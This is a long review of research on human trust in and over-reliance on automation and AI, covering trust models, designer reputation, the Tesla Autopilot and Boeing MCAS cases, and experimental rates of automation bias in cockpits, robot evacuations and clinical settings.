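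The maker's reputation and experience with the same system in another role can also affect these expectations. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the assistant checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy at each. For every ten points higher that people rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected three to four points more at the start of the next. Some carry-over is reasonable when people know nothing else about a system, but skill at grammar is weak evidence of skill at planning a trip. Lee and See call this failure to separate trust in one function from trust in another poor specificity, and a chatbot that does many jobs through one window does little to help people avoid it.

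### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

The classic experiments on trust during use took place in a simulated orange-juice plant. In their 1992 study, Lee and Moray had each participant run two pumps and a heater, each of which could be controlled automatically or manually. Participants did 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40.

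Trust fell when a pump failed, and it did not fully recover as soon as the plant worked again. After larger faults, trust fell further and took longer to recover. When the faults continued, trust fell for about six trials. It then began to recover even though the faults had not stopped, perhaps because the operators had learned what to expect and how to work around them.

Lee and Moray described this with a time-series equation:

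**T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)**

where

- T(t) is trust after trial t
- P is the plant's performance
- F is the fault, if there was one
- a(t) is random variation
- the A and φ terms are constants estimated from the data.

In words, trust on each trial depends on trust on the previous trial, and on the plant's performance and any faults in both trials. The first term gives trust its inertia. As a simplified example, which leaves out the previous trial's performance and faults, assume that 70% of trust carries over from one trial to the next, normal performance adds 2.4 points and a fault subtracts 3. While the plant runs well, trust stays at 8 (0.7 × 8 + 2.4). A single fault lowers it to 5. Over the next three good trials it rises to 5.9, 6.5 and 7.0, and after five it is still about half a point below 8.

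This account has two weaknesses. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) notes that the instructions asked participants to judge the plant by its predictability and dependability, among other things, which may itself have tied their ratings to performance. The equation is also linear, so with the numbers above, a fault on every trial would eventually drive trust to −2 on a scale that starts at 1.

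Lee and Moray's other main finding, published in 1994, was that trust alone did not predict whether operators used the automatic controls. Operators tended to use them when their trust in the automation exceeded their confidence in running the plant by hand, and to take over when the reverse was true. An operator who rates the automation at 6 and their own skill at 8 will probably work by hand, while a colleague who rates the automation at 4 and their own skill at 2 will leave it on despite trusting it less. Habit and personal preference also played a part, so a small change in either rating did not always make an operator switch. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, investigated the relationship in four experiments with the simulated plant.

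The rule may not hold for every kind of automation. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) did not find the same pattern in a more highly automated system. Biswas and colleagues, whose participants either accepted the AI's output or did the work themselves, found that this choice depended mainly on beliefs about the AI's accuracy and only slightly on self-confidence. The difference could arise because a plant operator gets constant feedback on their own manual control, whereas someone asked to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city may have only a vague idea of how well they would do it.

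### Expecting a near-perfect machine

People must have expected few errors for their trust to fall so sharply after one. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) tested this in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* with nearly 275 university students. The students looked at slides of terrain around Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. They had help from an aid they believed was either a machine or another person.

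Before they started, the students expected the automated aid to do better than the human one. Yet they were more likely to neglect a helpful machine than a helpful person, and they preferred their own judgement to both. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed this contradiction to a "perfect automation" schema, the assumption that a machine will almost never be wrong. This assumption makes a machine's mistake more surprising than a person's, so people notice and remember it. Later researchers have studied the rejection of algorithms after errors as a separate problem.

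In a second set of studies with the same kind of slides, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues tracked how students' trust in the aid changed with use. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even if it was reliable. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students' trust rose again, and so did their reliance on it.

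The explanation increased students' trust and reliance as much for bad aids as for good ones. Knowing the cause of a mistake makes it less alarming, but it improves people's decisions only if it helps them tell which outputs to doubt. The students also had a simple task and little to lose, so an operator who has seen an alarm fail in a chemical plant might be harder to reassure.

### How often a system errs, and when

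People tend to trust a system more when it is more reliable, but the relationship is loose. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), which summarises the experiments since Lee and Moray's, reports that successes raise trust and failures lower it, and that a failure has a much stronger effect than a success. Over a whole session, though, people can be slow to learn how good a system is. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, they revised their estimates of the assistant's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as fast as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The two findings are compatible because someone can lose trust sharply after a single failure and still have a poor idea of how often failures occur.

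People may also keep obeying a machine after their opinion of it falls. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem and colleagues, 2015), a home robot made obvious mistakes and then asked visitors to do odd things, such as throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant. The mistakes made visitors rate the robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but didn't substantially affect whether they did what it asked.

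Whether an early error does more harm than a late one depends partly on how people combine their experiences. In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault takes the same amount off trust whenever it happens, and then fades. An alternative treats trust as a running tally:

**trust = α ÷ (α + β)**

where α is the weighted total of successes so far and β the weighted total of failures. Suppose a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3. For a new user with α = 8 and β = 2, trust is 0.80, and one failure brings it down to 0.62 (8 ÷ 13). For an experienced user with α = 80 and β = 20, trust is also 0.80, but the same failure lowers it only to 0.78. In both cases it takes twelve successes in a row to get back to 0.80. The tally also stays between 0 and 1 however many failures there are.

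*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) compared a tally model of this type with an equation like Lee and Moray's, using 39 people's ratings of a robot. The tally model predicted the ratings better, and its developers attributed this partly to the way trust settles as people gain experience. The result supports the idea that first impressions count for more, although the comparison considered only the robot's record, not what the people did.

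In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai and colleagues had people operate a robot that became unreliable at different points in a run, and asked them to rate their trust throughout the run as well as at the end. An early drop in reliability lowered trust at the time, but the loss did not show up in the final questionnaire. Hancock and colleagues found that studies of robots had measured trust almost exclusively by asking people once, after they had finished, so much of the field would have missed this loss. In an earlier experiment (2012), Desai and colleagues found that drops in reliability also changed when and how often people switched the robot's autonomy on or off. In the 2013 study, feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people shared control with it, independently of their trust.

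Trust also depends on the kind of mistake a system makes. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, gave people an aid for spotting targets. For some people the aid failed only on difficult trials, and for others it also failed on easy ones. People who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed its help, and their overall performance suffered. It made no difference whether the aid had missed an obvious target or reported one that was not there.

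Their reasoning would have been sound about a colleague, since a person who fails at an easy task will usually fail at a hard one. But the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. A system can misread an image that a child would understand and still outperform specialists on another, so a mistake on an easy task is weaker evidence than it seems that the system will fail at hard ones. Correct answers to easy questions, which people can check, may also lead them to trust answers they cannot check, and that inference is just as unsafe.

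Muir and Moray found in their process-control experiments that any sign of incompetence in a pump reduced operators' trust, even when it did not affect the plant's output. Operators then came to distrust other functions of the same component, but not separate components.

### Human-like presentation

Designers can raise trust by making a system seem more like a person. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) summarises two of the experiments on this. Waytz and colleagues gave a simulated self-driving car a name, a gender and a voice, and people trusted it more than the same car without them. Natarajan and Gombolay varied several features of a robot and found that human likeness was among the strongest predictors of both trust and compliance with the robot's advice. The second result matters more for over-reliance because it also covers whether people followed the advice.

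Human-like wording in a product description does not seem to have the same effect. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, wrote two descriptions for each of 16 fictional products, only one of which presented the software as something that knows, decides or tells people things. They showed 954 people pairs of similar products, one described in each style, and asked which they would be more likely to trust or which would give better output. People were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description. The type of product mattered more, and age was the only personal characteristic linked to a preference for either style. Nobody used the products, so the study is evidence about advertising and journalism, not about conversations with a machine that answers in a friendly voice.

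Estimates of how much anthropomorphism increases trust vary across meta-analyses, from almost nothing in the correlational studies of robots that Hancock and colleagues pooled to 0.32 in Yu's (0.28 without one outlying study). Differences in circumstances explain some of this variation. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, found a stronger effect when people dealt with the agent remotely than when they met it on site, and when it acted as a servant rather than a collaborator. If the effect is weaker in person, online experiments will tend to overstate how much a human-like appearance increases trust in a robot on a factory floor.

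Human likeness also affects how much trust people lose when a system makes errors. In *Almost Human*, de Visser and colleagues (2016) gave people advice that slowly became less reliable, and presented the adviser as a computer, an animated character or a person. People's trust fell less the more human the adviser seemed, especially when they were uncertain. Because the advice got worse in every case, people with a human-like adviser were slower to recognise that they should stop trusting it.

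## Do people trust the machine or the people who made it?

An officer who trusts a GPS receiver may be trusting the device, the company that built it, or both. Trust in the device should rise and fall with the device's record. Trust in the company can lead the officer to keep relying on a bad receiver because the company has a good reputation, or to doubt a good receiver after a company scandal.

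Communication researchers have two rival hypotheses about the source, meaning whom or what people think they are dealing with. One is that people respond to the computer itself as a source. The other is that they treat the computer as a medium and respond to someone behind it, such as the programmer.

### Do people respond to a computer or to its programmer?

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the two hypotheses by changing only what they told participants. In the first experiment, everyone had the same interaction with a computer, but Sundar and Nass told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the software's programmers. If people normally think of the programmer when they use a computer, both groups should have responded alike, but their responses differed significantly. The second experiment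 replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and the groups differed again.

*Are people polite to computers* reports two earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. In the first, 30 people did a task with a computer and then rated its performance, some on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when he asks about himself than when a third party asks about him, and participants likewise gave kinder ratings when the computer they had worked with asked the questions. The same programmers presumably programmed both computers, so politeness towards the programmers should have raised the ratings on both. The second experiment, also with 30 people, found the same effect with voice.

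These results show that people can direct social habits at a machine without thinking of its makers. They do not show that the makers never matter, or that people trust the machine more than its makers, since politeness is not trust. Being told that a computer is really a programmer is also strange, which may have changed some of the responses. And the computers of 2000 were not associated with a famous company the way a chatbot is now.

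The choice between the machine and its makers may be a false one. Solomon and Wash (2014) point out in *Human-What Interaction* that anyone using a connected device is dealing with hardware, software, engineers, companies, advertisers and other users. They argue that nobody can attend to all of these at once, so people focus on a few at a time. On this view, a driver might think about the car while it changes lanes and about the manufacturer after reading of a recall.

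Theorists disagree about whether trust in a maker counts as trust in the machine. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls it trust between people "by proxy" and leaves it out of its model, on the grounds that a machine has no intentions of its own. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) argues that trust in AI always includes trust in its developers, because the people who design and deploy a system help determine whether it deserves trust. The disagreement is partly about definitions, and either way, people can rely on a system because of what they believe about its maker.

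### When trust in the maker carries over

Trust transfer occurs when people's trust in a maker or institution carries over to the system it provides. The idea comes from marketing, and *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that technology researchers rarely discuss it. Users do report it, though. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), six programmers said they trusted Google's Gemini because Google had made it. One wrote that its origin in "a reputable company" helped them "trust the suggestions". *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a study of people who use a computer-vision app, also found that knowing the developers affects how users judge an AI's ability, integrity and benevolence.

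The best evidence that trust in the maker affects trust in the system comes from four randomised experiments in *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024). Trust in the creator carried over more strongly to the system when the creator could steer it, meaning direct its goals and behaviour. It carried over less strongly when the user could steer the system or when the system acted autonomously.

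Trust in a company can carry over less to its system without people trusting the system less. Suppose people rate their trust in two companies at 2 and 6 out of 7, and each extra point of trust in a company adds 0.6 points of trust in its system. Trust in the two systems will differ by 2.4 points. If user control cuts the transfer to 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.8. The distrusted company may gain from giving users control, while the trusted company benefits less from its name.

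The pattern makes sense as an inference, because a company's character is good evidence of how a system will behave if the company directs it, and weaker evidence if someone else does. Autonomy is a harder case because a system that acts without instructions still behaves as its makers trained or programmed it to. Users who disregard the maker because the system seems independent may be ignoring useful evidence.

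People's trust in a machine can depend partly on what the organisation using it has said, even if that organisation didn't make it. In *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, Ghasemaghaei (2026) gave 349 employees a hiring scenario in which an AI's recommendation either matched or contradicted the firm's stated policy. When it contradicted the policy, people felt that the firm had broken a promise, had less faith in the AI's integrity and relied less on its recommendation.

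National institutions may have a similar influence. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Those who trusted institutions more favoured DeepSeek, the domestic model, over ChatGPT by a wider margin, in both emotional trust and perceived competence. The sample leaned towards young students, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which kind of trust came first.

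### What makes an AI company trusted?

For *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to rate 27 imaginary companies each, which gave 16,200 ratings. Each company was good, middling or poor on each of five features. A company that was poor on all five scored about 2.9. The table shows how much each improvement added to that score.

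| Feature | Middling level | Best level |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how its technology works | +0.87 (selectively) | +1.82 (fully) |
| Considers society and customers | +0.69 (sees benefits to society) | +1.52 (also takes feedback) |
| Follows outside standards | +0.47 (national) | +0.62 (international) |
| Training data | +0.43 (large public set) | +0.02 (small purpose-built set) |
| Reliability | +0.12 (some complex settings) | +0.14 (many complex settings) |

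Openness and concern for the public counted for roughly ten times as much as reliability. But even the least reliable company in the study made technology that could "perform its tasks in standard environments", so participants could reasonably assume that the product would work for them and look for other differences.

The result for explanations is more worrying. The descriptions said only that the company gave explanations, not that a customer could understand them. Prissé and colleagues suggest that publishing an explanation inspires confidence by itself. A company could gain that confidence with a document that nobody checks, even though it may be sensible to assume that experts will read it and complain if something is wrong.

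Research on brands and automated vehicles contains more argument than measurement. *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ingram, 2023) cites Celmer and colleagues (2018), who complain that discussions of trust in these vehicles often discount the brand. They argue that a driver's trust in a mass-produced car is always trust in a particular brand's car, because the design reflects the brand and its engineers.

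### Why trust in designers can be blind

Users rarely see the choices designers make. A clerk using a payment screener can see that it has stopped a payment, but not who set the threshold, which sanctions list it searches or what it does when a name is missing. The clerk can learn from experience how often the screener is wrong on familiar payments, but has to assume that somebody competent considered the unfamiliar ones.

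Parasuraman and Riley observed that automation replaces the operator's errors with the designer's more than it removes human error. Ingram pairs this with Culley and Madhavan's (2013) point that a machine reflects the competence, biases and limitations of the people who created it. The two kinds of error also spread differently. If a hundred clerks each misread a rule now and then, they will stop different payments, and a colleague may notice the inconsistency. If the designer misreads the rule, every copy of the software will stop the same payments, and comparing copies won't reveal the mistake. British courts convicted sub-postmasters on figures from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software, whose workings the accused could not inspect.

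Designers can also make wrong assumptions about the user or about another product, and testing the machine alone will not reveal these errors. The makers of the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and autopilot each made a wrong assumption about the other's device.

### What "Autopilot" led drivers to expect

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. The name is Tesla's description of what the system is for, and a system's purpose is one basis for trusting it. Tesla has defended the name by pointing out that pilots also supervise aircraft autopilots, though most car buyers have never flown an aircraft.

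In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, asked 2,005 American drivers about five driver-assistance systems, telling them only the systems' names. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other systems, including Cadillac's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, the figure was no more than 33%. Some of the drivers must have heard of Autopilot already, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the name from that of Tesla's publicity.

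In a study of 90 people for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) avoided this problem by inventing names. They introduced the same system to some participants as "AutonoDrive", with training that emphasized its abilities, and to others as "DriveAssist", with training that emphasized its limits. In the first group, 42% said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 11% in the second. Because the training changed along with the name, the study is better evidence about marketing as a whole than about the name alone.

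Once people own the car, a system's name does not by itself determine how much they trust it. In 2022 Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, also of the Insurance Institute, surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. Of Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise has a vaguer name than Autopilot, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. Drivers may reasonably take that permission as a sign that the maker considers it safe. The three brands also attract different buyers, which could account for part of the gap.

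The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It found 211 crashes in which a Tesla ran into a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The agency blamed a weak system for keeping drivers engaged, combined with controls that let them use Autopilot in too many places. It also said that the name could lead drivers to overtrust the automation, and that competitors generally used more cautious words such as "assist". The crash data can't show how much of the inattention came from the name, since drivers may also stop watching after months without trouble.

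A federal jury in Miami considered the question in August 2025. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached for it while his foot was on the accelerator. His Tesla went through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. Tesla argued that he was at fault and had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge let the verdict stand in February 2026.

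In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars there. Neither the jury nor the department had to decide whether drivers trusted Tesla or the car. A new owner's trust in the car is hard to separate from trust in Tesla, because nearly everything the owner believes about the car's abilities has come from the company.

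### What pilots took on Boeing's word

The Boeing 737 MAX is a purer case of reliance on designers, because many of its pilots did not know the automation existed. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

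Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew could neither trust nor distrust it. They relied on Boeing to tell them what they needed to know, and on the regulator to check.

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was itself relying on Boeing, because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about how MCAS worked. The group, which set training requirements, had agreed to leave MCAS out of its report, so airlines' manuals and training left it out too. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

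The designers' most serious error was to assume that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds and follow the existing procedure for a runaway tail control. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested the unwanted nose-down movement without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. The Lion Air crew also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

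Knowing about a design choice does not always let the user correct it. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew had that information. They switched off the electric tail control, as the procedure required, but could not move the tail by hand at high speed.

### Trust in AI companies and use of their products

Recent surveys do not fit well with the idea that people rely on AI because they trust its designers. If that idea were right, the most trusted companies would have the most-used products, and people who distrust the companies would mostly avoid their products.

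Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, surveyed 11,259 people in late 2024. All of them used some kind of AI or smart technology, which could be a chatbot but also a smart watch or a robot vacuum cleaner. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 in AI, in companies that develop it and in social media giants. Average trust in AI companies was below the midpoint of 4 in ten of the twelve countries. Five of the countries show the range:

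| Country | AI in general | Companies developing AI | Social media giants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.55 | 4.59 | 4.03 |
| South Africa | 4.45 | 4.37 | 3.76 |
| Japan | 3.81 | 3.93 | 3.45 |
| United States | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.02 |
| Ireland | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.45 |

Trust in AI and trust in its developers are almost equal in every row. People may not separate the two, or they may only be giving similar answers to similar questions. One sign that they do separate them is that people who felt confident about learning to use AI trusted AI more in nine of the countries, but trusted AI companies more in only three. The wording also matters, since the survey gave Google as an example of an AI developer and its parent, Alphabet, as an example of a social media giant, and social media giants scored lower everywhere.

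*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of about 1,100 Americans. People who trusted AI companies also tended to trust AI technologies, with a correlation of 0.67. But trust in government correlated with trust in AI technologies almost as strongly (0.62), although the government did not build them. Much of the link between trust in companies and trust in their products may therefore reflect a general readiness to trust. People also trusted the technologies slightly more than the companies (3.91 against 3.42 out of 7), although the questions used different formats.

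The most detailed comparison of trust and use is *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. All of them had used an assistant in the past month, but only 35–37% of each major assistant's users expressed trust in AI broadly. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Anthropic's Claude for 7%, yet among the 592 people who ranked both for trust, 59% put Claude higher.

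Reputation seems to matter to people who have not used a product. Among those who knew of ChatGPT but did not use it, 54% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, and for Gemini the figure was 60%. These people must have been judging by the name, the company or what others had told them. For Claude, the figure was 41% among non-users and 76% among users. Zou concludes that newer companies earn trust through use. But the gap could also arise because people who distrust an assistant are less likely to start or keep using it.

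Low trust alongside heavy use is good evidence that people don't use AI simply because they trust its makers, though that trust may still play a smaller role. Someone may doubt that a company will protect their data or put safety before profit, and still expect its chatbot to answer correctly. They may also use it only where a mistake would do little harm, or because an employer pays for it.

Very few studies measure trust in designers directly. Survey questions are about "companies", which include everyone from the chief executive to the advertising department, rather than specifically about the people who chose the thresholds or the training data. The meta-analyses of trust in automation group factors by person, system and setting, and have no category for the maker. Prissé and colleagues knew of no earlier study that focused on how an organisation's reputation affects public trust in AI,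 and their own participants rated companies without using a product. To find out how much over-reliance comes from faith in designers, researchers would have to vary what people believe about the makers, keep the machine's performance the same, and record how often people follow the machine when it is wrong.

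## How often do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Published rates range from about 7% to 100%. Some of that range reflects real differences between tasks and people, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers counted. Nearly all the figures come from simulations in which researchers planted the machine's errors.

### Simulated cockpits

The best-known figure comes from a flight simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), *Electronic Checklists*, in which pilots faced an engine emergency. An automated checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of those pilots followed the advice even though other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automation can account for at most the other 50 percentage points. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026),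 in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite the result as evidence that automation can override established habits, but do not say how many pilots took part. In a small group, one or two different decisions would change the percentages substantially.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied omission errors in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. They had 24 people without pilot training steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. For some, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants noticed 33% of the faults the system missed when its rate was constant and 82% when it varied.

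In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges noticed nearly all the failures. The 33% came from people who were busy with two other tasks, so by Moray and Inagaki's standard it does not prove complacency.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) provides stronger evidence because it included a group with no automation. Eighty students did a simulated flight task, some with a highly reliable computer aid and some without. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered, while students with it responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though this went against their training and the gauges showed that the aid was mistaken. The students knew the gauges were always right, so this was over-reliance even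 when judged strictly by what they could have known.

### A robot in a staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, a Georgia Tech experiment by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), 26 people each followed a robot to a meeting room. The robot guided 13 of them efficiently and led the other 13 on a roundabout route, entering the wrong room and circling twice, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). While each person was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the person opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 people (100%) followed it.

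The sample was small. Even if 13 out of 13 people follow a robot they have just seen go wrong, the true rate could be as low as about 75%. The robot was also pointing to an exit, so it is doubtful that these people followed a machine that was wrong. People in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the door they know, and a robot that directed them to the nearer exit would be useful. The results from the 26 participants do show that a poor record had little effect on reliance.

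The researchers then tried three variations on another 16 people:

- Five people saw the robot break down on the way to the meeting room, and an experimenter told them it was broken. All five followed it during the fire.
- For another five, the robot was still standing where it had broken down when the alarm sounded. Four followed its directions.
- For the last six, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Two went in, two waited beside the robot, and two left the way they had come.

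R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. But only the last six people received plainly bad directions, and two of them obeyed.

Computer simulations had led the researchers to expect more caution. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), about half the participants reported less trust in a robot after it had guided them badly in an online maze. In the simulated evacuations described in Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), 75% of people followed a robot towards an exit if it had made no earlier mistake, and 60% did if it had. When a crowd was also running the other way, fewer than 12% followed a robot that had made a mistake.

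*The Development of Overtrust* suggests as one explanation that people rely on a robot more when they feel in danger, perhaps because they are glad to hand over responsibility. But participants gave the staged fire low scores for realism, according to co-author Alan Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. They may instead have followed the robot because they assumed the researchers had put it there to be followed. Experimenters call this a demand effect, and it is hard to rule out when people know they are in a study. Few participants noticed the exit sign, according to the same slides, so many may not have weighed the robot's directions against an alternative.

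### A robot at a dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues largely avoided demand effects by not telling people they were in an experiment. They placed a remote-controlled robot outside two locked Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors warned against admitting strangers, and students had received an email about thieves less than a week earlier.

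Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let in the plain robot, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery for a fictional company, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. A member of one group asked the plain robot whether it had a swipe card. It repeated its request, and the group opened the door. In 15 encounters someone mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and in 13 of those people helped it anyway. People who mentioned a bomb were more likely to help than those who did not, but the difference could have been due to chance.

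Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which is a broad definition because most people would also hold a door for a human courier. They cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas on 71 of 75 attempts. The experiment had no human stranger making the same request at the same doors, so it cannot show that people overtrust robots in particular. The robot was also asking for a favour rather than giving advice. Comparing the plain robot with the delivery robot is more informative, because a box and one sentence of explanation raised the entry rate among people on their own from 19% to 76%.

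### Prescriptions, mammograms and tissue samples

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs in nine simulated cases, with correct software alerts, incorrect ones or no software. They told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should check a drug reference. When the software failed to warn of a dangerous prescription, the rate at which students missed the danger was 25 to 33 percentage points higher than among students without software. When it raised a false alarm about a safe drug, students accepted the alarm in 52% to 66% of cases.

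Correct alerts helped by a similar amount, cutting missed dangers by 38 to 47 percentage points. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* reports that, in relative terms, correct support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% overall and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from clearly normal to highly suspicious. They were given suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists classified correctly.

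| Experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping readers and how much from wrong ones misleading them.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone, as a baseline, and then with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall. But in 38 of 560 estimates (6.8%), a pathologist who had been right changed to a wrong answer because of wrong AI advice.

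*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a more recent pilot study, tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians on 21 short cases each, with an AI recommendation that was wrong in 11 of them. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones, although they learned after every case whether the AI had been right. They rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point lower than in the correct ones on a seven-point scale, so some evidently had doubts and accepted the advice anyway. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their credentials.

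### Comparing the rates

| Experiment | People | How often the machine was wrong | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues | Pilots | In the engine-fire advice | Traditional checklist | 75% shut down the wrong engine, against 25% |
| Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh | 24 non-pilots | Missed 12.5% or 44% of faults | Changing reliability | Noticed 33% of failures, against 82% |
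| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | 80 students | Seldom | No aid | Caught 59% of unreported events, against 97%; followed 65% of wrong advice |
| Robinette and colleagues | 26, then 16 more | Poor guidance beforehand for half of the 26 | Efficient robot | All 26 followed; 2 of 6 obeyed plainly bad directions |
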